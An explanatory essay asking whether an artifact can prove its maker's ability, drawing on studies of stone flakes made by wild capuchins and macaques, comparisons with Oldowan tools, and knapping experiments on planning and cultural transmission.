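# Can an artifact show that its maker exceeded a given level of ability?

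## The question and the terms it needs

People often judge a maker's ability from the thing it made. Archaeologists estimate what extinct human ancestors could do from the stones they chipped, chess arbiters search a player's moves for signs of computer help, and researchers rate AI systems by their outputs. These judgments assume that a less able maker would not have produced the same thing. That assumption has become doubtful for early stone tools.

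Sharp stone flakes are the main evidence for the first technology of the hominins, the members of the human lineage after it split from that of chimpanzees. Archaeologists long took a collection of such flakes as a sign of hominin work. Then Proffitt, Luncz and colleagues (2016), in *Wild monkeys flake stone tools*, reported that wild bearded capuchin monkeys in Brazil break stones on purpose and unintentionally produce similar sharp-edged flakes. A monkey picks up a rounded cobble and hammers it against other cobbles embedded in a cliff face. The reason is unclear. The monkeys often stop to lick the battered surface and may be after mineral dust, according to Scientific American's *Wild Monkeys’ Stone “Tools” Force a Rethink of Human Uniqueness*. The University of Oxford's *Monkeys are seen making stone flakes so humans are ‘not unique’* (2016) suggests that they may want to remove lichen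 for some unknown medicinal use. Nobody saw a monkey cut or scrape anything with a flake. So a flake that looks like an early hominin's knife may be an unintended by-product of a monkey hammering stones.

### Terms

The word *artifact* needs some care. Philosophers usually mean by it an object that someone made intentionally, for a purpose; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the standard definition. An older entry in the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that an animal can make one. Its example is Betty, a New Caledonian crow who bent a straight wire into a hook and lifted a bucket of food with it. But the entry leaves most unintended products out. On that usage, anyone who calls the capuchin's flake an artifact has already decided that the monkey meant to make it, which is the point in doubt. Here an artifact is any product that someone examines for what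 it reveals about its maker, intended or not: a flake, Betty's hook, a set of chess moves, a text, a proof. The *maker* is whatever produced it, whether a person, an animal, an AI system or a natural process. A river that knocks two cobbles together is the maker of the chip that falls off. (Archaeologists call a naturally broken stone that looks worked a geofact, and keep "stone artifact" for the work of humans, their ancestors and other animals.)

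The other terms are quicker to define.

- A *capability band* is the range of products that a stated class of makers can produce under stated conditions of time, help and number of attempts. One example is everything that wild capuchins can leave behind in a year of unaided pounding.
- A *discriminator* is a person, rule or trained model that assigns an artifact to a class of maker, or judges whether it exceeds a band. An archaeologist sorting a tray of flakes into "hominin" and "monkey" is one.
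- A *diagnostic feature* is a property that is common in the products of one class of maker and rare in those of the alternatives. A neatly drilled hole in a stone would separate humans from monkeys at once.
- *Equifinality* means that different processes lead to the same end product, so that the product alone cannot show which one occurred. Nut cracking and deliberate toolmaking can both end in a sharp flake.
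- A *false positive* is an artifact from within the band that a discriminator judges to exceed it, such as a monkey's flake that a curator files under hominin tools.
- A *false negative* is an artifact from beyond the band that a discriminator places inside it, such as a carefully shaped cutting tool that an excavator throws away as broken rock.

The width of a band depends heavily on the conditions in its definition. A club player playing alone, with five minutes for the whole game, has a much narrower band than the same player with a week and a chess program.

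Exceeding a band is also different from coming from a different maker. If a hominin strikes a plain flake that a monkey could equally have struck, the flake lies inside the monkey band. A discriminator would be right to place it there but wrong to name a monkey as the maker. The *misattribution rate* is how often a discriminator assigns artifacts to the wrong class of maker, with a separate figure for each direction of error.

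Researchers can also declare equifinality too early. *On Equifinality in Faunal Analysis* (2017) considers an ancient bone heap that contains mostly dense bones. Someone may have carried the softer bones away, or animals may have gnawed them beyond recognition. In the paper's models, these two histories leave different heaps, but the usual statistical methods had been too weak to detect the difference. Archaeologists had often given up hope of telling them apart. Two flakes that look alike may likewise differ in some property that nobody has measured yet.

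### Who made it, on purpose or not, and with what ability

People tend to confuse three questions about an artifact: who made it, whether the maker meant to make it, and what the maker was able to do. The capuchin flake shows the difference between them, because researchers watched the maker at work.

A capuchin made the flake. Alisson (2016), reporting for the news agency of a São Paulo research funder, says the capuchin clearly meant to smash the rock, but as far as anyone can tell it did not mean to make a flake. The flake shows that the capuchin could grip a cobble and strike another stone with it, hard and repeatedly. It is not evidence that the monkey knows a sharp edge cuts, or that it can picture a tool in advance and work towards it. An archaeologist who dug up the same flake from old sediment and took it for deliberate toolmaking would name the wrong maker, invent a purpose, and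 credit the maker with knowledge it may never have had.

An archaeologist can also change their view of who made a tool without changing their view of how much skill it took. At Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, excavators found a fossil of *Paranthropus boisei*, a large-toothed hominin that lived alongside early *Homo*, in direct association with stone tools. Some researchers concluded that *Paranthropus* had made them, but reconsidered when *Homo habilis* turned up at a site nearby, though nothing about the stones had changed. Proffitt, Reeves and Bandini (2026), in *Parsimony, homology and the continuity of stone tool use in the hominin*, use the case to warn how quickly the presumed maker can change. They write that when several hominins are candidates, *Homo* commonly gets the credit by default, even where *Paranthropus* fossils are present.

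Knowing that a hominin made a flake doesn't show that the hominin meant to make it. Hominins probably cracked nuts and pounded other foods with stones, which could have produced flakes by accident, as monkeys' pounding does. *Impacted Bones*, on tool use in early hominins, argues that the monkey flakes cast doubt on the assumption that early hominins must have made theirs on purpose.

### A lower limit without an upper one

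Of the three questions, the one about ability has the most one-sided answer, because a product can at best set a lower limit on what its maker could do, not an upper limit.

*Evidence, Inference and Human Evolution* (Pain 2022), a philosophy thesis on the study of ancient minds through material remains, calls this reasoning a minimal-capacity inference. The archaeologist works out the minimum mental capacities anyone would need to produce a tool and credits its maker with them. Pain's example is the Levallois technique, in which the toolmaker shapes a block of stone so that a final blow frees a flake of a planned form. The archaeologists Thomas Wynn and Frederick Coolidge argued that this takes long-term working memory, which is fast, accurate recall within one narrow domain. It lets a chess expert picture the board on hearing the name of an opening. Neanderthals used the technique for thousands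 of years, so Wynn and Coolidge concluded that Neanderthals had this kind of memory.

Let *r* be the least ability that suffices to make a product, and *a* the ability of its maker. We can infer that *a* ≥ *r*, so showing that the maker exceeded a level *L* requires a product with *r* > *L*.

Even the lower limit on the maker's ability holds only if luck, help and copying can be ruled out. Pain notes that the tool must come from a standing ability, one its maker can exercise again with some reliability, and luck becomes a better explanation with every extra attempt. A player who takes each move from a chess program has shown only an ability to relay moves, and a student who copies out a proof has shown only an ability to copy. Researchers disagree about whether early toolmakers learned their technique from one another or mostly worked it out individually, and *Free hand hitting of stone-like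 objects in wild gorillas* expresses doubt that the stones alone can settle the question. If the toolmakers did learn it from others, then somebody had the ability to invent the technique, but not necessarily the person who made a particular flake.

Nobody can observe *r* directly in the product, so it has to be estimated, and the estimate can fall. When capuchins were found to produce numerous flakes, Tomos Proffitt, the lead author of the 2016 study, said in the University of Oxford statement that this challenged earlier ideas about the minimum mental and bodily complexity such flakes require. The estimate also depends on a theory of how minds work. In a thesis chapter written with Anton Killin, Pain points out that one family of theories explains skilled toolmaking by mental templates, working memory or even language, while another explains the same actions by trained perception and bodily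 habit. The same handaxe gets a higher minimum under the first family than under the second, so a confident claim that its maker had "at least" a certain ability can depend heavily on a theory that the claim leaves unstated.

An artifact cannot show that its maker lacked greater ability. A grandmaster can play a beginner's move, and a modern archaeologist can strike a flake as crude as anything from the Stone Age. Wynn and the primatologist William McGrew wrote in 1989 that for prehistory one can assess "only the minimal abilities needed" to produce what excavators find. The most sophisticated things a population did may have left no durable trace. Proffitt and colleagues similarly argue in their 2026 paper that a species may be able to use tools but seldom do so. Bonobos rarely use tools in the wild, which may reflect their ecology or social life rather than a lack of ability.

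Wynn has defended an exception. The Oldowan, an early stone industry, changed very little over some 0.9 million years, on the dates Pain and Killin use. Wynn argues that if its makers had had much more sophisticated minds, some sign of this should have appeared in that time, so the lack of any sign is evidence that they lacked the ability. Pain and Killin find the 1989 version of this argument "a bit fast", because one may also say that the evidence leaves the question open. They contrast it with an imaginary Bronze Age village in Crete where excavators find no symbols. Nobody should conclude that the villagers could not use symbols, given how much evidence there is that people elsewhere used them, both then and long before.

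Wynn's argument seems to have some force, but only for whole populations over very long periods and for abilities that would have left lasting traces. A single plain flake adds almost no support to it.

### How stone breaks, and what the pieces are called

A knapper shapes stone by striking one stone, the *core*, near its edge with another, the *hammerstone*. A good blow splits off a thin, sharp piece called a *flake*. Fine-grained stone that is equally strong in every direction tends to break along a smooth, curved surface, which Archaeology Magazine's *New Thoughts on Ancient Stone Flakes* (2016) compares to a scallop shell. This kind of break is called *conchoidal fracture*. When monkeys pound stones, the one that loses flakes is often the hammerstone itself, so researchers use the term "flaked piece", which doesn't imply any intent.

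A flake has a fresh inner face, where it came away from the core, and an outer or dorsal face, which was part of the core's surface before the blow. Most of the marks archaeologists record lie on these two faces or on the small struck area between them. *Wild macaques challenge the origin of intentional tool production* (Proffitt, Reeves and colleagues, 2023) describes what several of these marks usually indicate.

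| Mark | What it is | What archaeologists take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The patch of struck surface that comes away with the flake | Its area stands in for control of the hammer; small facets on it point to preparation of the core |
| Bulb of percussion | A swelling on the inner face, just below the point of impact | A conchoidal break |
| External platform angle | The angle between the platform and the outer face | Whether the blow fell on an edge that suits flaking, usually one under 90 degrees |
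| Cortex | The weathered natural skin of the stone | A lot of it means the flake came off early, before much other flaking |
| Dorsal scars | Hollows on the outer face where earlier flakes came off | Repeated flaking, and the directions of the earlier blows |

Archaeologists also count the faces of a core that have lost flakes. Flaking is unifacial on one face, bifacial on two, and multifacial on several.

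No single mark has ever been enough to establish deliberate flaking, so archaeologists traditionally looked for several features that rarely occur together in nature: many pieces in one small area, kinds of rock in proportions that the local geology would not supply, repeated conchoidal flakes with distinct platforms and bulbs, cores with overlapping scars, and signs that the knapper had picked edges with workable angles. Archaeologists chose these criteria to rule out rivers and rockfalls, and the criteria do little to rule out an animal that pounds stones every day.

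*Flake production* (Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) summarises the rough order of the early industries. The oldest is the Lomekwian, from West Turkana in Kenya, at 3.3 million years. It has large cores and flakes with traces of pounding as well as flaking, though other researchers contest the evidence for it. The Oldowan, from about 2.9 to 1.6 million years ago, has smaller cores and flakes and is the first industry to become abundant across the landscape. Its early sites are associated with both *Paranthropus* and *Homo habilis*. The Acheulean, from about 1.7 to 0.3 million years ago, has large cutting tools such as handaxes and shows a marked rise in skill. Archaeologists usually link it to *Homo erectus* and its close relatives.

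The monkey flakes matter most for the Lomekwian and the Oldowan, which have the simplest products. Individual monkey flakes can fall within the Oldowan range, but Proffitt and colleagues found differences when they compared whole assemblages (all the stone pieces from a site).

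## Check what less able makers produce: stone flakes made by monkeys

To judge that a flake is beyond what monkeys can produce, an archaeologist has to know what monkeys produce. Until about ten years ago, there was little evidence of this. Chimpanzees and several monkey species crack nuts or shellfish with stones, but they mostly leave whole hammers and battered anvils, and the fragments around these usually lack the features archaeologists look for in flaked stone. Three field studies led by Tomos Proffitt, from 2016, 2023 and 2025, have since provided more evidence. Each describes the broken stone left by one population of wild monkeys.

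### What the monkeys leave behind

| | Bearded capuchins (2016) | Long-tailed macaques (2023) | Yellow-breasted capuchins (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Serra da Capivara, Brazil | Lobi Bay, Thailand | Fazenda Matos, Brazil |
| Activity | Striking stone on stone | Cracking oil palm nuts | Cracking the nuts of two local plants |
| Rock | Quartzite | Fine-grained limestone | Fine-grained siltstone |
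| Pieces analysed | 111 | 1,119 | 357 |
| Source of the pieces | Breakages the team watched, the surface, excavations | 40 nut-cracking spots | 11 nut-cracking spots |

According to Scientific American, the researchers in Serra da Capivara collected the stones they had watched capuchins break and gathered others from the surface and from nearby excavations, as they would at a human site. They could fit some of the flakes back onto the stones they came from. The monkeys often knocked several flakes off one stone, and Morton (2017) reports in *Monkeys smash stone tool theories* that about half of the flakes showed conchoidal fractures. Yet the monkeys had no interest in producing flakes, and the most a capuchin did with one was to put it on the embedded rock and try to smash it too.

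Macaque flakes are much harder to dismiss as an oddity than capuchin flakes, because they come from an ordinary way of getting food. The capuchins get no food from striking bare stone against bare stone, and no other wild primate was known to do it.

A macaque sits, puts a nut on a stone anvil and hits it with a stone held in one hand, often shielding the nut with the other. Sometimes it misses, and if the hammer hits the anvil near an edge that happens to have an angle below 90 degrees, a flake can come off. The Lobi Bay macaques are not used to people, so Proffitt and colleagues studied their technique from about 100 hours of camera-trap footage. In 2017 and 2021 the team collected stone from a square metre around each of 40 anvils.

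The 1,119 pieces included 133 complete flakes, 86 broken ones and 27 hammerstones that had lost flakes. The rest were hammers, anvils and debris. Of the complete flakes, 73.7% carried at least one scar from an earlier flake. Sixty-nine had a clear bulb of percussion, given in the paper as 75.7%, so that percentage must be based on about 91 flakes, not 133. The flaked hammerstones had lost seven flakes on average, and one had lost 21. The team fitted 70 pieces back together in 21 sets, which shows that some hammers had lost one flake after another from the same edge. Archaeologists had treated this kind of repetition as a sign of deliberate flaking.

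The yellow-breasted capuchins at Fazenda Matos crack nuts differently. They stand upright, lift the stone to head height with both hands and bring it down hard, sometimes with a small jump. Proffitt and colleagues found 125 nut-cracking sites there and collected stone from 11 of them. Of the 357 pieces, 13 were flaked hammerstones, with 119 scars longer than a centimetre between them, or about nine each. The capuchins' flakes were larger than the macaques', but only four of the 14 technological attributes recorded on complete flakes differed significantly between the two species. Capuchins in Brazil and macaques in Thailand leave much the same kind of flake when the rock is similar, despite their different techniques.

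One large flake from Fazenda Matos has a cluster of impact marks on its inner face and three small adjoining scars along one edge. Archaeologists call such later chipping of an edge *retouch*, and they associate it with deliberate toolmaking. Proffitt and colleagues think that a monkey picked up the flake and used it as a small hammer, which chipped the edge by accident. Nobody saw this happen. They infer it from the location, a nut-cracking site away from any watercourse, and from the absence of signs of trampling. If they are right, it is the only reported case of a monkey both producing a stone tool and using it. One genuine case is enough to put accidental retouch within the range of what monkeys can produce. But it is a poor guide to how often they produce it, and it gives an excavator with fifty retouched flakes from one site no reason to doubt that the retouch was deliberate.

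### The band depends on the rock as well as the animal

Cleverer animals do not necessarily leave more convincing flakes. Fragments from chimpanzee nut cracking lack most of the diagnostic features that the 2016 team found on the capuchin flakes, and so do flakes from captive bonobos that people had taught to knap. *Nut Cracking Tools Used by Captive Chimpanzees* reports that fragments from the chimpanzees' stones can resemble archaeological flakes in size and shape, but says the process is different, because a knapper aims at the stone while a chimpanzee aims at the nut. The same paper notes that the trained bonobos' flakes differ clearly from Oldowan ones. The capuchins' flakes were therefore more like hominin tools than the bonobos' flakes were, even though only the bonobos were trying to make a sharp edge.

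Proffitt and colleagues (2025) attribute the presence or absence of flakes mainly to the rock. Uniform, fine-grained stone yields conchoidal flakes when an animal pounds with it, and coarser stone doesn't. Lobi Bay has both kinds of limestone. Most of the flakes and flaked pieces there are fine-grained limestone, and most of the angular debris is the coarser, weathered kind.

If an archaeologist compares the flakes chimpanzees leave on coarse rock with hominin flakes of fine-grained lava, the hominin flakes will look far beyond the apes' range, but some of the gap may be due to the lava. The comparison has to use the same kind of rock, or at least allow for the difference. The known range of monkey flaking also keeps growing as researchers study more populations. Macaques added flaking as a by-product of feeding, and yellow-breasted capuchins added larger flakes and possibly retouch, and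 all of this evidence comes from a handful of places. The absence of a feature from monkey flakes found so far is therefore only moderate evidence that no monkey can produce it.

### How many monkey flakes could an Oldowan site contain?

The 2023 paper has the most detailed comparison with hominin stones. Proffitt and colleagues compared the macaque flakes with flakes from 17 East African archaeological sites, dated between 3.3 and about 1.5 million years ago. They first plotted each attribute on a common axis and found that every macaque flake fell within the hominin range.

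That result is weaker than it sounds. Seventeen sites give a wide range, and a flake can fall within the range on every attribute and still have an unusual combination of them. A height of 1.95 metres is within the adult human range, and so is a weight of 45 kilograms, but hardly anyone has both. The technological data for the Lomekwian, the oldest industry, also came from just three digital models of flakes.

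The team then tried to measure how far macaque flakes could pass unnoticed in a hominin assemblage. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw flakes at random from one Oldowan site. To keep the comparison fair, no sample is larger than the smallest assemblage in the study.
2. Take out a share of these flakes, 5% to begin with, and put randomly chosen macaque flakes in their place.
3. Compare the mixed set with the original on six attributes together: external platform angle, platform area, number of platform facets, number of dorsal scars, number of scar directions, and the share of the outer face that cortex covers.
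4. Repeat this 1,000 times for each site, and raise the share of macaque flakes in steps of ten percentage points until the difference becomes statistically significant.

According to the paper's results section, macaque flakes could make up between 30 and 70% of an Oldowan assemblage before its central tendency, roughly its typical values, changed significantly. The discussion section gives "around 20 to 30%", and the main text doesn't explain the discrepancy. One range may cover all the sites and the other only the stricter cases, but that is a guess. The lower range is safer to rely on, and even a fifth of an assemblage would be many flakes.

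The result seems to be good evidence that, if hominins at an old site both cracked nuts and knapped, a sizeable minority of the flakes there could be by-products of nut-cracking without noticeably changing the site's overall statistics.

### Why this does not make the flakes indistinguishable

The test compares Oldowan flakes with a mixture of Oldowan and macaque flakes, which remains mostly Oldowan until the macaque share passes one half. Because it never compares macaque flakes with Oldowan flakes directly, it can't show that nobody could tell a macaque flake from an Oldowan one.

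A little algebra shows how much this dilutes the difference. The test that the team used, the Cramér test for two samples, looks at how far apart flakes are in the space of the six attributes. Let *X* and *X′* be random flakes from the first group, and *Y* and *Y′* random flakes from the second. Up to a constant factor, the test in its usual form estimates

*D* = 2·E|*X* − *Y*| − E|*X* − *X′*| − E|*Y* − *Y′*|,

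where E stands for the average and the bars for distance. *D* is zero when the two groups have the same distribution and grows as they separate. Now let the first group be a mixture in which a share *p* of the flakes comes from macaques. Write *D*₁ for the value of *D* that one would get from pure macaque flakes against pure Oldowan flakes. Then

*D*(mixture, Oldowan) = *p*² · *D*₁.

With 30% macaque flakes, *p*² is 0.09, so the test has to detect a difference only about an eleventh as large as the one between the pure groups. With 20%, *p*² is 0.04. The cap on sample size makes detection even harder. A non-significant result at 30% is therefore compatible with a large difference between the two kinds of flake.

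Suppose we replace five of 30 Oldowan flakes with macaque flakes that all carry a bright red stain, which no Oldowan flake has. A standard test (Fisher's exact test) that compares this mixed set, with five stained flakes out of 30, to the original set, with none, gives a *P* value of about 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. So the two sets don't differ significantly, even though anyone could pick out the macaque flakes, which make up a sixth of the mixed set.

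Comparing typical values also misses differences in spread. Suppose two groups of flakes have the same average platform angle, 80 degrees, but in one group nearly all the angles lie between 70 and 90, while in the other they run from 40 to 120. A flake with an angle of 115 degrees almost certainly belongs to the second group.

When Proffitt and colleagues compared whole groups one attribute at a time, the macaque flakes were smaller and thicker than most of the hominin ones. They also had less cutting edge for their mass and significantly fewer platform facets than the flakes in every archaeological assemblage the team sampled. The six attributes in the resampling test did not include thickness or cutting edge for mass, although the latter matters in a knife. If the team had included them, the macaque flakes might have been detectable at a lower share.

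Five of twelve Oldowan assemblages did not differ significantly from the macaque flakes in external platform angle, which implies that the other seven did. The paper's discussion nevertheless lists this angle among the attributes that do not differ between nut cracking and intentional flaking.

None of this evidence measures how well archaeologists could sort a mix of macaque and hominin flakes. Lydia Luncz, who worked with Proffitt on all three studies, is confident they would do badly. If the macaque assemblage turned up in East Africa, she told Scientific American's *What Stone-Wielding Macaques Can Tell Us about Early Human Tool Use*, "everybody would think they were definitely made by early hominins". She may well be right, since the assemblage meets most of the traditional criteria. But she is predicting how people would judge the stones, and the study only compared measurements, without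 testing whether anyone could sort unlabelled flakes. Proffitt made a milder claim to Gizmodo, calling the macaque record "partly indistinguishable from some hominin artefacts".

### Where whole assemblages differ

In the 2025 paper, Proffitt and colleagues compared more monkey flakes, from Fazenda Matos and Lobi Bay, with two groups of Oldowan flakes, one older and one younger than 2 million years. They also compared the flaked pieces. This time the groups differed in most of the attributes that archaeologists use.

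| Attribute | Monkey assemblages | Oldowan assemblages |
|---|---|---|
| External platform angle | Larger and more variable | Smaller and more uniform |
| Platform facets | More often none | More often present |
| Cortex on the outer face | More flakes entirely covered | Fewer flakes entirely covered |
| Dorsal scars | More flakes with none | Fewer flakes with none |
| Faces flaked on each flaked piece | Mostly one | More often two or several |
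| Size of flakes | More varied | More uniform |

Most of these differences are what we would expect from an animal that isn't trying to make flakes. A monkey cracking nuts doesn't prepare a platform. It has no reason to turn the stone over and work the other side, or to keep going once the hammer becomes awkward to hold. Its flakes therefore tend to come from the outer surface of the stone and from a single face. At Fazenda Matos, 77% of the flaked pieces had scars on only one face, all running in one direction. The greater variety in size is perhaps the most informative difference, because a skilled knapper can make similar flakes repeatedly, which rarely happens by accident.

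The 2023 paper found no clear systematic difference between macaques and hominins in dorsal scars, scar directions or cortex, but that didn't prove there was none. It compared the macaque flakes with those from each archaeological site separately, and some of those sites have few flakes. The later paper, which did find differences, pooled the Oldowan flakes into two large groups and added a second monkey population. The change in results is probably due partly to the larger groups, which let smaller differences reach significance, and partly to the Fazenda Matos flakes, which have higher platform angles.

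But comparing assemblages can also mislead, depending on which attributes are compared. Proffitt and colleagues used *principal component analysis*, which condenses many measurements into a few combined scales, and plotted each assemblage as a single point. The macaque assemblage fell among the Oldowan ones. The Fazenda Matos assemblage fell among those of the Early Acheulean, the later industry known for its handaxes, and the Serra da Capivara assemblage was separate from both groups.

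The three measures that separated the assemblages were core size, the number of scars on each core and the ratio between the two. At Fazenda Matos the local siltstone comes in large slabs and the nut-cracking yellow-breasted capuchins hit it very hard, so they score high on measures that in hominins go with skill, though nobody thinks they knap like *Homo erectus*. An archaeologist who ranked toolmakers by these measures would put the monkeys above many Oldowan knappers. Proffitt and colleagues conclude that the size of cores and flakes need not reflect the maker's body size or skill, and depends more on the rock.

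A difference between two assemblages also doesn't identify the maker of a single flake. If 60% of monkey flakes and 40% of Oldowan flakes lacked facets (invented figures), a few hundred flakes would show the difference clearly, but one unfaceted flake would be only weak evidence that a monkey made it.

### Objections to stressing the similarities

Several specialists think that the studies put the emphasis in the wrong place. John Shea, a paleoanthropologist at Stony Brook University, called the 2016 study good but thought it a mistake to stress what capuchin and human stones have in common. Two things can be alike because they share an ancestor, because they arose independently, or because an observer happens to see an analogy. "In evolution, only differences matter," Shea told Tarlach, in *Monkey See, MONKEY SMASH! Are Monkeys Making Hominin-Style Stone Tools?*

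Shea named three differences between monkeys and hominins. Monkeys' tools are much bigger relative to their bodies. Hominins often carried their tools over long distances. Hominins also aimed to make sharp edges, and marks on butchered bones show that they cut with them.

Shea seems right that a feature two makers share can't help tell them apart. But the similarities do show which artifacts can no longer serve as evidence of a hominin, and before 2016 archaeologists did use flakes of this kind as such evidence. The differences Shea points to also give little help with a lone flake. To use proportional size, an archaeologist must already know who struck the flake, which is often the question, and the 2025 results suggest that size is a poor guide anyway. An archaeologist can sometimes tell from the source of the rock that a flake was transported, or from wear on its edge that it was used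 for cutting, but can't tell either from its shape.

Sonia Harmand, the archaeologist who led the excavation of the 3.3-million-year-old tools at Lomekwi, objected on other grounds. In 2016 she accepted that the capuchin flakes would not look out of place at an Oldowan site, but said that they resembled only the simplest Oldowan pieces and that other Oldowan pieces showed far more sophistication and planning. She also said that the Lomekwi tools are much larger than the capuchin flakes and made of different rock. However, she told the Los Angeles Times that the first hominin tools could have looked like the capuchins' (*Wild monkeys make sharp stones that look like human tools, study finds*, 2016).

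She responded more sharply to the macaque study. She told *Science* that anyone who wants to prove flaking should examine the cores before the flakes, a remark repeated in Smithsonian magazine's *Stone Flakes Made by Monkeys Raise Questions About Early Human Tools*. In the macaque material she saw only "random, accidental" breakage, without organisation or control.

Planning is easier to see in a core than in a flake, because a core can preserve a long sequence of blows, while a flake preserves one blow and traces of a few before it. The 2025 comparison supports her preference for cores, since monkeys mostly flake one face and Oldowan knappers often worked several. But "random" is too strong a word, because the macaque hammerstones have scars that overlap in orderly rows. A monkey that holds a flat stone the same way each time will keep hitting the same edge. When the 2023 team compared the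 macaques' flaked pieces with those from seven archaeological assemblages, the number of flaked faces differed significantly in only two. The hominin pieces older than 2 million years, taken individually, differed from the macaques' only in maximum dimensions. Cores may therefore help least at the oldest sites, where the doubt is greatest. But with 27 macaque pieces, the team could easily have missed a moderate difference, for the same reasons as with the flakes.

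Jason Lewis, another Stony Brook paleoanthropologist, said in the same coverage that some flakes at ancient sites may come from monkeys, but that this is a hypothesis somebody needs to test. The resampling result shows how many such flakes could be present without changing the statistics, but not that any are present.

### What Proffitt and colleagues do not claim

Proffitt and his colleagues do not think the macaques want the flakes, and no one has seen the monkeys use one. "As soon as a flake falls on the floor, it just stays there," Proffitt said in Connecticut Public's *Stone flakes made by modern monkeys trigger big questions about early humans* (2023). Luncz thinks the hard part of stone technology is using a sharp edge, and that this is where monkeys and hominins differ.

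Proffitt and colleagues also don't claim that monkeys made the known African tools, or that early hominins made all of theirs by accident. Proffitt told New Scientist, in a remark quoted by Smithsonian magazine, that he would not call all the old material unintentional. He claimed that archaeologists cannot be certain that every flake in the early record was deliberate. He and his colleagues also treat the idea that hominins discovered flaking through such accidents as a hypothesis. The monkeys' behavior shows that pounding could have supplied the flakes, but not that any hominin picked one up and learned from it.

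Proffitt and colleagues side with the traditional view that deliberate flaking was a central activity in the Oldowan as a whole. Oldowan toolmakers often chose fine-grained stone for flakes and harder igneous stone for hammers, at least after 2 million years ago, and there are signs of selection before that. The striking surfaces of early Oldowan cores also lack the battering that covers a monkey's hammerstone. Their doubts concern assemblages with many signs of pounding. They argue that the more of these signs an assemblage contains, the more likely it is that pounding also produced the flakes, and that archaeologists then need evidence beyond the flakes and cores to conclude that the flaking was intentional.

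## Test whether a simpler maker would suffice

Field studies record what monkeys leave behind, but not what they could make if they had a reason to. A capuchin that has no use for a sharp edge may still be able to produce one on purpose. So researchers also run experiments. They pick a product that supposedly requires some ability, give materials and a motive to makers who lack that ability, and see whether those makers can produce it anyway.

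Suppose an archaeologist claims that nobody can shape a handaxe without first seeing someone else do it. One person who does it without having seen it done refutes the claim, even if a hundred others fail. (Likewise, a human who independently re-derived a result first found by an AI system would show that the result was within human reach.) If everyone fails, how much this supports the claim depends on how thorough the test was. The participants may have had the wrong kind of stone or given up after an hour.

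A success counts only if the maker lacked the ability in question and the product is the kind of thing the claim was about. Most arguments over these experiments concern one of those two conditions.

### Knapping without a plan

In *Experimental Insights into the Cognitive Significance of Early Stone Tools*, Moore and Perston (2016) describe an experiment that removed planning from knapping. Mark Moore, an experienced knapper, marked every place on a stone where he could strike off a flake. A random number generator picked one of them, and he struck off as large a flake as he could there. He then marked the changed stone again, and the generator picked the next place. He couldn't work towards any shape, because he never knew where the next blow would fall.

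He struck 29 large cobbles and 30 smaller flakes until each had shrunk below a set weight, which took 1,115 blows. Every blow changed a stone's shape, so Moore and Perston counted 1,115 cores, though these are successive stages of the same 59 stones.

All 59 stones became bifacial at some point, though nobody was trying to flake two faces. This happened because each flake leaves a hollow in the core, and the edge of that hollow is often a good place from which to strike the adjoining face. Fifty-six of the cores, from 26 of the stones, were long and flat enough to count as handaxes under a scheme devised for Olorgesailie, an Acheulean site in Kenya.

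Wynn and Coolidge took the Levallois technique as evidence of long-term working memory in Neanderthals. In Moore and Perston's experiment, 18 of the random blows (1.6%) removed a broad flake that earlier blows seemed to have prepared. The resemblance to Levallois is incomplete, because a Levallois knapper also prepares the platform, which the experiment's rules forbade. But Moore and Perston point out that random blows produced some of the features Wynn and Coolidge relied on. They also quote Wynn and Coolidge's own standard that if simpler actions could have left the same traces, "the simpler explanation must be favoured".

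To count as a handaxe, a core had to be less than 0.76 times as wide as it was long. The random handaxes averaged 0.71, so many of them only just qualified, while the large tools from Olorgesailie averaged 0.57. The two groups had nearly the same thickness relative to width. Moore and Perston say that their pieces look more like "proto-bifaces", the crude early forms, than like the symmetrical handaxes of the later Acheulean.

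This seems to be strong evidence that a crude handaxe can be made without anyone intending its shape, but it isn't evidence that an unskilled maker could produce one, because an expert chose the possible platforms and struck every blow. Moore and Perston also acknowledge that no one thinks hominins picked their platforms at random.

### Toolmaking without a teacher

Teaching may only speed up something that people could work out by themselves, so testing whether a skill has to be taught requires seeing whether people can learn it without teaching. In several earlier experiments, researchers taught people to knap and found that better teaching gave better results. They concluded that early hominins must have passed the skill on to one another, but this doesn't follow from their results.

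Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022), in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, tested 28 adults in Germany, one at a time, for four hours each. Each participant had a painted glass hemisphere, a river cobble, a block of granite and a box with a reward inside. A rope held the door of the box shut. The experimenter asked the participants to get the reward and never mentioned cutting or stone tools. Participants answered a questionnaire about their prior knowledge of knapping only after the test, so that the questions couldn't suggest the idea to them.

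Twenty-five of the 28 participants had never seen or tried knapping. All 25 used at least one knapping technique, and 22 made and used a cutting tool without prompting. Most first tried other ideas, such as battering the rope or untwisting its fibres. Two participants had never heard of stone tools, and each made a cutting tool within 24 minutes.

The flakes had platform angles in the Oldowan range but shallower platforms, which fits earlier findings that beginners' flakes differ from those of skilled knappers. Snyder and colleagues suspect that people could reach the skill of the best Oldowan knappers by practising alone, but this is still an open question.

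One objection is that the participants were modern Germans, not ancient hominins. They had presumably all used knives and seen broken glass, and a glass hemisphere is unusually convenient to knap. Snyder and colleagues reply that a single success by a naive member of any species would show that a technique doesn't require copying. That logic is sound, and their 25 successes refute the claim that knapping cannot arise without someone to copy.

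But the claim could also be that a hominin with a much smaller brain than ours could not have worked out knapping alone. The success of modern adults is barely relevant to that claim, since they are not less able than early hominins. They had no example to copy, but they had everything else a modern human brings to a problem, including a lifetime of skills copied from other people.

### A novice's plan and an expert's hands

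Handaxes are harder to test in this way, because a beginner who fails to make one may not know how to plan it, or may have a good plan but be unable to hit the stone accurately. To separate these two causes, Ferar, Moos and colleagues (2026), in *Stone tool shaping without direct cultural transmission*, used the "puppet method", which Moore had earlier proposed as a thought experiment. A novice decides which piece of stone should come off next, and an expert, the "puppet", removes it.

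The procedure went as follows.

1. The novice looked at a target shape and a blank piece of material while the expert, Elena Moos, faced away. The target then went into a closed box.
2. The novice traced the outline of one flake on the blank with a pen.
3. If Moos was at least 90% certain that she could remove that piece with a single flake, she did so, choosing the hammer, the angle and the force herself. Otherwise the novice had to choose again.
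4. The novice looked over the result and traced the next flake, until they thought they could get no closer to the target.

The first study used glass blanks and 12 invented shapes, so that Moos could not know what the novices were trying to make. Four novices completed 45 attempts. Two people then matched each finished piece to the shape it most resembled. One, who had helped design the study, got 27 right, and the other, who knew nothing about it, got 26. Guessing would have given about four.

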